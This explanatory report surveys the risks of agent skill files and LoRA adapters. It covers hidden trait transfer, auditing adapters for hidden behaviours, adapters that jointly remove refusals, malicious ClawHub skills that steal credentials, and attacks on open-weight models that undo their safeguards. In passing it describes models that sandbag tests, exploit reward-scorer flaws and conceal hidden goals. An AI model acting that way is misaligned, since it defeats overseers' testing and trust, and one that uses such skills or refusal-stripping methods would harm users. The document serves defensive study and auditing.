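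The model may have learned only to argue for whatever claim the user states, rather than to be persuasive in general. In every training example, the user stated a claim and the model argued for it, and the test prompts also contained a claim. This habit would still be harmful in a product that discusses conspiracy theories with users, but it might not appear in conversations where nobody states a claim. Training on a mixture of one-sided arguments and balanced answers might prevent it, though Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

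The study is also limited to one small model and one dataset of harmless arguments. It measures attempts to persuade, whether or not they would work on a person, and may miss some attempts because it didn't count arguments against a claim. Steering the model towards evil, flattery or even persuasion did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade, so the persona explanation doesn't obviously extend to this case.

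### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Makers of adapters often train them on another model's answers, and the adapter can pick up traits that aren't visible in those answers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and call it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes their main experiment. The researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to prefer a certain animal or tree, such as owls. They then had it write sequences of numbers and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

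The method that passed on a harmless preference for owls also passed on misalignment. A student model trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher model gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Reading or filtering the data therefore isn't enough to show that it is safe.

Abilities can also pass from one model to another through answers to general instructions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher learned to count letters in words and then answered general instructions from Alpaca. A student adapter trained on those answers made the same base model better at counting letters. In the most effective set-up, accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher without the skill, stayed at the base model's level.

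The effect is much weaker between different base models. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano had an accuracy of 9.8% before training on the same Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% afterwards. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect between different base models using far more data. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent. The same paper cites work in which traits passed between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers.

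*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that telling a teacher model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it love owls. In a student with a different base model, the shift that best reproduces the numbers may have little to do with owls. As this explanation predicts, preferences that the researchers couldn't produce by steering, such as those for raccoons and giraffes, also failed to transfer.

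Adapters may be particularly prone to subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The title may overstate the finding, since Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose.

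Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. A tester whose system prompt differed from the user's could easily miss the trait.

When Swadha and colleagues distilled skill documents into adapters, the teacher and student shared a base model, as in Cloud and colleagues' main experiment. Anything else in the teacher's prompt might therefore have passed to the adapter along with the skill.

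Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces the risk, and the intended skill can still pass through the teacher's answers. But the maker loses the convenience of using the base model as its own teacher. Nief and colleagues describe another remedy, from Schrodi and colleagues, that excludes from training the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions. This eliminated the effect in number sequences. In ordinary distillation, though, the student has most to learn from those tokens, so excluding them could remove much of the skill.

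### Do skill documents carry the same risks?

A skill document doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase the model's safety training. Its effects end once the text is no longer in the prompt, except for anything the agent has already done or written down.

Text can still change how readily a model refuses. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to between 1.8% and 5.5% of requests before any fine-tuning, depending on which of several ordinary system prompts it had. This threefold difference is small compared with the increase to 31.8% after training on the Alpaca dataset.

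Documents can also have unintended side effects. The instruction to persuade people with facts, for example, made one version of GPT-4o less accurate. A document can also directly instruct a model to do something harmful. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which many models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics when told to. A person can read such an instruction before loading the file, but can't spot a similar risk by reading the numbers in an adapter.

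An adapter generated from a document lacks this advantage. The document may be harmless and easy to read, but the user loads a change to the weights, and its side effects depend partly on the hypernetwork's training. Approving the document therefore doesn't replace testing the adapter, both alone and with any others the user plans to load, because some harms appear only when adapters are combined.

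## Can a skill file be checked before it is used?

A skill file can be only partly checked before it is used. A skill document is ordinary text, so a person can read it before an agent does, and a typical one takes about four minutes. But its folder may also contain programs, and its instructions may send the agent to files stored elsewhere. An adapter is much harder to check, because it consists of millions of numbers and nobody can tell what they do by looking at them. Researchers have had some success translating adapters back into words, but the systems they have trained for this recover almost nothing from the most common kind of adapter.

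The two types of file also need different checks. The main danger with a skill document is that it gets an agent to do something harmful straight away, such as run a program that steals passwords. An adapter instead changes how the model behaves, perhaps only on certain subjects or after a certain phrase, so a user might not notice anything wrong for a long time.

### Turning an adapter back into a document

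Swadha and colleagues tried to reverse the process that turns a document into an adapter. Their methods started with an adapter and its base model and had to write the document that the adapter came from. The researchers first listed the key instructions in each original. An AI judge then decided whether the new document stated each one fully, partly or not at all:

share recovered = (number stated fully + ½ × number stated partly) ÷ total number of instructions

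A document that states three of ten instructions fully and two partly scores 40%.

They compared three ways of reading an adapter:

- **Encoding the weights.** A network compresses the whole adapter into a short input for a language model, which writes the document.
- **Looking up words and instructions.** A program finds the words most closely linked to the adapter's changes, and a network retrieves 30 lines that seem to fit the adapter from a bank of about 209,000 instructions. A language model writes the document from these.
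- **The Executing Writer.** This method runs the adapter instead of analysing its numbers. It attaches the adapter to the base model, along with a second small adapter that the researchers trained to make the model write out the document.

A language model can score some points just by writing generic advice. To measure this, the researchers also ran each method with an adapter for a different skill, but still compared its output with the original document. If a method reads the adapter, its score should fall to nearly zero in this test. The table gives results for 37 skills, in per cent.

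| Method | Instructions recovered | Recovered with the wrong adapter | Content with no basis in the original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copying the most similar known document | 26.9 | – | 66 |
| Encoding the weights | 22.7 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Looking up words and instructions | 22.3 | 1.6 | 54 |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7 | 1.5 | 39 |
| Executing Writer, adapter plus looked-up text | 43.7 | 1.3 | 39 |

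Encoding the weights worked equally well with the wrong adapter, so the method was only producing plausible documents. The researchers estimate that it extracted about one bit of information per 1,000-token document. Identifying one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits.

The weights do contain more than that. For all 37 skills, a separate network picked out the right document from 237 candidates. This method could show whether an adapter matches its label, but a correctly labelled adapter might still contain one bad instruction that the label doesn't mention.

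Running the adapter probably works better because the base model already computes what the changes do. A network given only the numbers would have to learn to simulate that computation from a few thousand examples.

Even the Executing Writer missed more than half of the instructions, and over a third of what it wrote had no basis in the original. The exact scores are also uncertain. A second AI judge put recovery at about 60%, but it was often too generous. In one case, it accepted an instruction to cherry-pick data as a match for an instruction to avoid cherry-picking, which would be an unacceptable mistake in a safety check.

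Recovery was much better when the researchers trained adapters to recite their documents word for word. At rank 64, the Executing Writer recovered 90 to 93% of the prose from 41 such adapters. The recovered documents improved the base model's performance 85 to 91% as much as the originals did. This is close to a best case, because the adapters stored the text itself.

### Adapters that never saw a document

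Most adapters learn from examples of good answers, and the instructions behind those answers never appear in the training text. Swadha and colleagues tested this case with the 41 adapters they had distilled from skill documents. These adapters kept about half of the documents' benefit, but the Executing Writer recovered only 1 to 2% of the instructions from them, and the documents it wrote didn't improve the base model's answers. In a small test with eight skills, a version of the Writer trained on adapters of this kind recovered about 7%.

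An agent that wrote documents by comparing the base and adapted models' play in the household game worked better. It needed no special training. It could find the first move on which the two models differed and test what each would do in a given situation. The base model won about 25% of games without a document and 81% with the adapter.

| What the writing agent had | Games won with its document |
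|---|---:|
| One session with the right adapter | 58% |
| One session with the wrong adapter | 52% |
| One session with ten expert games and no adapter | 59% |
| Up to five rounds of revision, with the adapter | 65% |
| Up to five rounds of revision, without an adapter | 67% |

The adapter made little difference to these results because a capable agent can work out most of what it needs to play sensibly from the game itself. A good document therefore doesn't prove that the agent has read the adapter.

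The results were different when nobody could guess what the adapter had learned. One adapter converted software commands into settings files, following arbitrary conventions such as a fixed project name. With documents written from this adapter, the base model got 21% of the files exactly right, compared with none when the agent had the wrong adapter. On a task of sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule, the base model scored 87% with the right adapter and 65% with the wrong one.

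The researchers also hid rules in two household adapters, including the inventory check before the winning move. The agent's document included the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. Agents that had only expert games or the base model never found it. This is encouraging for safety because often nobody would guess an unwanted habit from the adapter's label. But the adapted models followed these rules in more than 85% of games, so the agent had many chances to see them. A habit that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would be much easier to miss.

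Documents written this way also work in models that can't load the adapter, as Llama-3.1-8B's improvement in the household game showed. But the adapter again wasn't essential for writing them. After several rounds of revision, Llama won 45% of games with documents written using the adapter and 41% with documents written without it, while Qwen3.5-4B won 39% and 56%, respectively.

Better tools for reading adapters would make it harder for companies to keep their instructions private. Swadha and colleagues warn that someone with a released adapter may be able to reconstruct the skill behind it.

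### Asking a model what an adapter changed

A short description may be enough for a safety check, and it is easier to produce than a whole document. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it.

They first made 4,760 small adapters, each with a hidden topic. One made the model bring up basketball, but only when the user's message contained a certain trigger code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. An AI judge scored its guesses from 1 to 5 for closeness to the real topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. The method also worked with types of trigger that weren't in its training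 data.

It couldn't find the triggers themselves. When Goel and colleagues trained it to name the code, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest this task is harder because the model has to work backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it. This weakness is tolerable for someone deciding whether to load an adapter, because the behaviour matters more to them than the trigger.

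A more serious limitation is that the method only detected the kind of change it was trained on, and people who check adapters don't usually know in advance what kind of problem to look for. A version trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on adapters that had learned news stories, barely better than asking the model directly.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix this with more variety and a larger base model, Llama-3.3-70B. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including models that gave bad safety advice and models that deliberately did badly on tests. They then tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and don't confess to them when asked. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created AuditBench to compare auditing methods.

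An investigating agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when its tools included an introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses for each model, so a person still has many wrong guesses to rule out.

False reports are the method's main weakness. Its answers mentioned deliberate underperformance 33% of the time for two models that did badly on tests on purpose, and 16% of the time for similar models that didn't. For another model, which had 52 related bad habits, the method reported 16 of the habits but never the hidden aim that connected them, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers.

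*LoRAcles* (2026) describes models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. To produce training data easily, the researchers trained adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trained the question-answering model to answer questions about those documents from the weights alone. This method achieved the best results so far on AuditBench and could describe some triggers. It kept improving as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters, about nine times as many as Swadha and colleagues had. Their attempt to encode the weights may therefore have failed partly because they had too little data, although answering a question is also easier than writing a document.

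*LoRAcle*, a similar reader for one of Qwen's coding models, passed its own version of the wrong-adapter test. According to its model card, it did worse with another adapter's weights than with random input, which suggests that it was using the weights. But the readers in *LoRAcles* still make up answers, and they report only the most noticeable changes. An adapter with one large harmless skill and one small harmful habit would therefore be difficult to check.

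### Screening adapters by the shape of their weights

A platform with thousands of uploads might want a quick score for each adapter instead of a description. A weight change can be split into directions, each with its own strength. *Watch the Weights* found that the strongest directions correspond to newly learned behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates a hidden behaviour by keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix.

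Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether these patterns could separate healthy adapters from unhealthy ones. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each, he measured how large the changes were, how evenly they were spread over different directions, and how closely they matched those of a typical healthy adapter. A simple classifier then correctly sorted 11 unseen adapters into healthy and unhealthy.

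The classifier could have been detecting the training method instead of the harm, because the healthy adapters had learned by imitating good answers, while many of the unhealthy ones had learned by preference optimisation with the preferences reversed. A fairer test compared two groups of adapters that differed only in their training data. One group was trained to prefer harmful answers and the other to prefer unhelpful ones. The classifier also separated these groups perfectly, but with only five adapters in the test.

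Paul trained the classifier on preference-trained adapters and tested it on adapters made by a third method. These adapters made the model produce nonsense, but the classifier rated every one of them as healthier than every unhealthy adapter it had trained on. A platform that accepts uploads from strangers can't assume that all the adapters were trained the same way.

The scores did have some connection with behaviour. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between score and compliance was 0.72. That might be enough to decide which uploads to test first, but not which to approve.

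Running the model can reveal things that the weights alone don't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of fine-tuned models with that of their base models and found strong traces of the training subject. Swadha and colleagues used a similar comparison on the adapter with the hidden inventory rule. At one layer, "inventory" was the most strongly linked word, while it ranked 447th and 5,113th for two other adapters. They chose the layer after seeing the results, so a real check would be harder. Most of these experiments also use adapters trained on one narrow task or topic, which probably leaves clearer traces than a broad mixture of training data.

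### Why testing files one by one isn't enough

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, showed that adapters which are harmless alone can remove a model's refusals when someone loads them together.

A platform can't test every combination in advance. With 10,000 adapters, the number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

and there are about 167 billion sets of three. If each test took one minute on one chip, testing every adapter alone would take a week, and testing every pair would take 95 years. The strength of each adapter also matters, so a pair that is safe at one setting may not be safe at another.

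The person who loads the adapters has a much easier job, because five adapters have only 26 combinations of two or more, and that person may need just one. Testing the final set-up before using it is therefore more practical than relying on each file's separate approval. The same is true when an adapter is used with a document, as the household adapter's trouble with a long document showed.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

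Attackers have already spread malicious skill files. The best-known cases involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and its skill marketplace, ClawHub. In an audit that The Hacker News reported in February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign. The attackers disguised them as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions to install other software first, which was malware.

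The malware could steal browser passwords, cryptocurrency keys and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. Attackers could easily publish these skills because ClawHub only required a GitHub account at least a week old. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account uploaded more than 300 of them. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-checking service VirusTotal, reports that the service also found hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days.

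The security company ESET later scanned about 60,000 skills by March 2026 and found around 600 malicious ones, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). By May, it had scanned nearly 900,000 and found over 3,000 malicious skills, plus more than 25,000 that looked suspicious. The share found to be malicious fell from about 1% to a third of 1%, while the number found rose about fivefold. ClawHub's 12% was probably unusual, because one large campaign had hit a small marketplace.

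The attacks have continued. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) described skills, found by the security company Acronis, that installed software to steal passwords, give attackers control of a computer, or mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Acronis also found malware on Hugging Face disguised as AI models and datasets, so a file offered as a model may be dangerous before anyone loads it. Later that month, the security company AIR Security found that another campaign had infected 487 public code repositories, many of them copies of well-known skills, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*.

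It is unclear how many people these skills have harmed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a family of skills installed more than 1.7 million times in total. But one user can install a skill many times, and Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, couldn't say how many people had lost data.

### Scanning and sandboxing

After the first attacks, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal's tools. PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* explains the process. The system computes a hash, a short code that identifies the exact contents of a file, and checks whether VirusTotal already has a verdict on it. If not, VirusTotal scans the whole package, partly with a language model that assesses what the skill does. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. It scans the skill again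 every day.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that scanners that inspect a skill when someone installs it miss a lot, especially if the attacker has disguised the harmful part. Harmful skills are hard to detect partly because harmless ones also run commands, open files and download tools. A skill may also do nothing wrong at first. ESET's *Security in AI Agent Platforms* describes supposed debugging helpers whose later steps led to the theft of login keys.

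A person who reads the file may miss things too. After analysing 35,878 skills for one report, VirusTotal published a separate post on this problem, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

It works better to run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can't do any damage. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built a system that does this. It labels sensitive information, such as passwords, whenever the skill reads it, then follows the labels to see whether the skill tries to send the information elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that the system caught 97% of attacks that the researchers had inserted into skills, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless ones. It caught 87% of real malicious skills.

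How useful those rates are depends on how common malicious skills are. The table applies the 87% and 2% rates to the two counts above, treating every skill not counted as malicious as harmless.

| | ClawHub audit | ESET's later count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skills examined | 2,857 | 900,000 |
| Malicious skills | 341 | 3,000 |
| Malicious skills caught | 297 | 2,610 |
| Malicious skills missed | 44 | 390 |
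| Harmless skills flagged by mistake | 50 | 17,940 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 86% | 13% |

In the larger collection, only about one flagged skill in eight would be malicious. A marketplace would annoy thousands of honest authors if it blocked every flagged skill, and would need a lot of staff to review them all by hand. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, so 100 machines would need around 16 days to test 900,000 skills. A large company could afford that, and a user who installs a few skills would hardly notice the delay.

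A sandbox's main limitation is that it shows only what the agent does during the test. If the agent skips a skill's harmful instruction, the system detects nothing wrong. This was the most common reason the system missed real malicious skills. An adapter whose bad behavior rarely appears poses a similar problem.

### Signatures, fixed versions and permissions

A digital signature lets a user confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Attackers have repeatedly used copies of popular skills with almost identical names, and signatures would help against these. Signatures work equally well for adapters, because checking one doesn't require understanding the file's contents.

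However, a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. In one campaign that Acronis studied, attackers distributed malicious applications with valid certificates obtained through a series of shell companies. They replaced each revoked certificate with one obtained through a different company. Honest publishers can also lose control of their accounts. Twenty of the repositories that AIR Security found belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token had been stolen.

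Fixing the version means the agent keeps using the exact file the user checked and doesn't accept updates automatically. This would have helped against the attackers that Zenity Labs found, who published harmless copies of existing skills and added malicious instructions only after people had installed them. The user can record the file's hash and refuse to load anything that doesn't match. But useful corrections don't arrive automatically either, so someone has to check each new version.

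A fixed version also covers only the files in the skill's own folder, not what the agent downloads later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a security firm's test that exploited this gap. The test skill was harmless, but by the firm's count it reached about 26,000 agents.

Lists of known malicious files help after someone has identified an attack. VirusTotal released an add-on that lets agents consult its records, but the strictest setting blocks only files identical to ones it has already flagged (VirusTotal, 2026). By default, the agent carries on if it can't reach the service. That keeps agents working during an outage, but a cautious organisation might prefer them to stop. Removing a bad skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from people's computers, so users have to delete their own copies.

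Limiting a skill's permissions can work even when every check has failed. A skill normally runs with all of the agent's access, including access its task doesn't need. A skill for filling in PDF forms, for example, only needs to read and write one folder. If the agent can't open anything else or connect to the internet while using the skill, a malicious version can steal little data and can't send it anywhere. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*, ESET adviser Jake Moore similarly recommends suspicion of any tool that requests sweeping access for a simple task.

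The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous set of permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these makes data theft much harder. The user or the software that runs the agent needs to set these limits. The list of pre-approved tools in an Agent Skills header can't protect anyone from a dishonest author, because the author writes it.

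Some skills need all three permissions to be useful. An email assistant has to read private messages, including messages from strangers, and send replies. With these skills, the user can require approval before the agent sends anything, though giving approval takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Permissions also do little to stop an adapter that makes the model say harmful things, such as dangerous medical advice or arguments for conspiracy theories. The best available check is to test the model with the adapter attached, including on subjects unrelated to the skill, because training on bad advice in one subject can lead to harmful answers in others.

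## Can a developer limit which skills others load into its model?

A developer can control most of what customers load into a model it hosts. Once it has published the weights, it can only make some skills harder to add. The method with the best evidence is to keep dangerous material out of the base model's training, or to confine it to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Even then, someone who has enough of the missing material can put it back.

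### Testing for skills that nobody has made yet

Most of a model's adapters don't exist yet when its developer decides whether to release it, so the developer can't test the model with them, as a user can with the adapter they plan to load. The model's scores without adapters also predict poorly what adapters will add, as the large gains in the household game show.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They looked at techniques that people apply after the first large training run, such as fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and choosing among several answers. For each one, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to achieve the same result:

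compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. If a fine-tuned model performs as well as an ordinary one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

Sometimes they had to infer C′. For example, one way of checking maths solutions raised a model's score by 8 percentage points, while a model trained with about 200 times as much computation scored 20 points higher than the original model did without the technique. If every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, the technique improved the score as much as training with 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the computation would.

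| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
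| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' published results, and those researchers may have chosen tests that suited their technique. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test. One estimate for maths was 1.2 million, which probably reflects the formula more than the technique.

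The difference in cost is better supported. The researchers estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford. A thousandth of that is $50,000, so many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to build one.

### How much margin to leave

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. If an unmodified model would become dangerous at 10²⁶ training operations, and later additions are worth ten times the computation, protections should start at 10²⁵. The right multiplier is hard to choose because it varies so much between skills. In one of their examples, fine-tuning on better-prepared scientific papers was worth about 5 times the training computation on general science tests and more than 67 times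 on maths.

Developers' safety frameworks, which tie stronger protections to levels of ability, have left room for later improvement in less exact ways. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). In 2025, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Agent this rating as a precaution. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar decision by Anthropic. The company turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Acting on such doubt leaves some room for improvement, but it does not show how strong an adapter the decision would cover.

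### Building the dangerous version first

A developer can replace some of this guesswork by trying to build the most dangerous version of its own model. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

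Further training nearly eliminated the model's refusals without lowering its general scores. The researchers also trained one version to do well at biology, with a web browser and data from experts. They trained another in hacking, on 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. It beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but not on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher on one internal test than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and lower on the rest. In outside tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser.

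The hacking version hardly improved. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the security training didn't fix, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. This fits the earlier evidence that a small addition works best when the base model already has most of the ability. The reassuring result therefore depended on a weak base model, and an open-weight model that already worked well as an agent could gain much more from the same training.

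OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download, and this contributed to its decision to publish. The comparison was rough. The researchers didn't give the rival models the same dangerous training, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have understated it, because they used fairly small datasets and simple agent software and didn't try restoring the documents they had filtered out of the original training. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each release is judged only against the last, small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous level.

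A test like this covers only the data and training methods that exist when the developer runs it. Because data and methods improve while the published weights stay the same, the result becomes less reassuring over time.

### Hosted and published models

A developer that hosts its model can repeat its tests whenever the situation changes. It can also intervene at several points that disappear once it publishes the weights.

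| Measure | If the developer hosts the model | If it has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen an adapter's training data | Yes, when customers train on its service | No |
| Test the model with the adapter attached | Yes, before anyone uses it | Only for adapters it obtains or makes itself |
| Monitor requests and answers | Yes | No |
| Withdraw an adapter | Yes | No, though a website may agree to delete its copy |
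| Withdraw the base model | Yes | No, because copies remain |
| Limit skill documents | Partly, by scanning prompts and restricting tools | No |

Screening the training data is the weakest of the hosted controls, because data that looks harmless can still do damage. Testing the finished adapter can catch this damage if the tests cover more than the skill it is meant to add. If the tests miss something, the developer can still notice bad behaviour in use and switch the adapter off.

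A developer may consider the advantages of publishing its model worth the loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues mention greater transparency, more independent research and less concentration of power. If the developer wants to publish, its main remaining way to limit skills is to change the base model before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out

According to O'Brien and colleagues, people usually need no more than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo the safeguards that a published model's developer added after training. The researchers therefore tested whether a model would be harder to modify if it had never learned the dangerous material.

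The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that contained the terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as one trained on unfiltered data on subjects other than biology.

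The researchers measured biological knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, adjusting all the weights in some runs and only LoRA adapters in others. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't weaken the protection, although it quickly undid the main alternative.

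This is strong resistance by the field's standards, but the attack was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At Thinking Machines Lab's prices, training an adapter for Qwen3-8B on the same amount of text would cost about $130. Collecting the right text may be harder than paying for the training.

Removing material entirely also seems to work better than reducing it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was about as capable overall and was trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology.

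Someone can also supply the missing knowledge without training. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A skill document could fill the same gap, and an agent with a search tool could find the material itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood documents and fine-tuning together.

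O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, a person could read it without the model's help. This is partly convincing, because their questions were trivial for anyone with the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not that it can carry out a long procedure from a manual. However, a novice might need a model to explain or apply a difficult text, and the test didn't measure that either.

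A developer that hosts its model could use this weakness. It could filter the base model, then connect it to a database of sensitive documents only for customers it trusts.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering. Their published descriptions often omit how much, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The same paper expresses doubt that filtering can remove abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is tied to defending them. Persuasion is probably even harder to remove, because leading models persuade people largely by supplying relevant facts, which no developer could filter out.

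### Training dangerous knowledge into a removable part

Filtering the training data takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer could train a second model on the full data for approved users, but that would double the most expensive part of the work. Several research teams have tried to get both versions from one training run by confining dangerous knowledge to weights that the developer can delete.

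In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The size of each change depends on the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues block some of these changes. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (mask) × (gradient)

The mask is 1 for weights that the example can update and 0 for all others. If virology text can update only a few weights, most of what the model learns about virology should end up in those weights.

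Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They directed what it learned from 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. The deletion badly damaged the model's predictions of both ordinary and virology text, and repairing the model took 32 steps of further training. They then retrained the model on two virology examples. Its error on virology text remained 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. The method had partly separated virology from ordinary text, but retraining on two examples is a very mild attack.

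When the researchers directed only the word "California" to one position in a model, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became linked to that position. They call this absorption. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, it tends to pick up related material that nobody has labelled. A filter has no such effect, so any dangerous document it misses trains the whole model.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a cleaner version of the method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia:

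1. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.
2. When the model read a biology article, only the reserved weights could change.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
4. For the remaining articles, they trained the whole model as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

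They then fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had trained on everything.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---:|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
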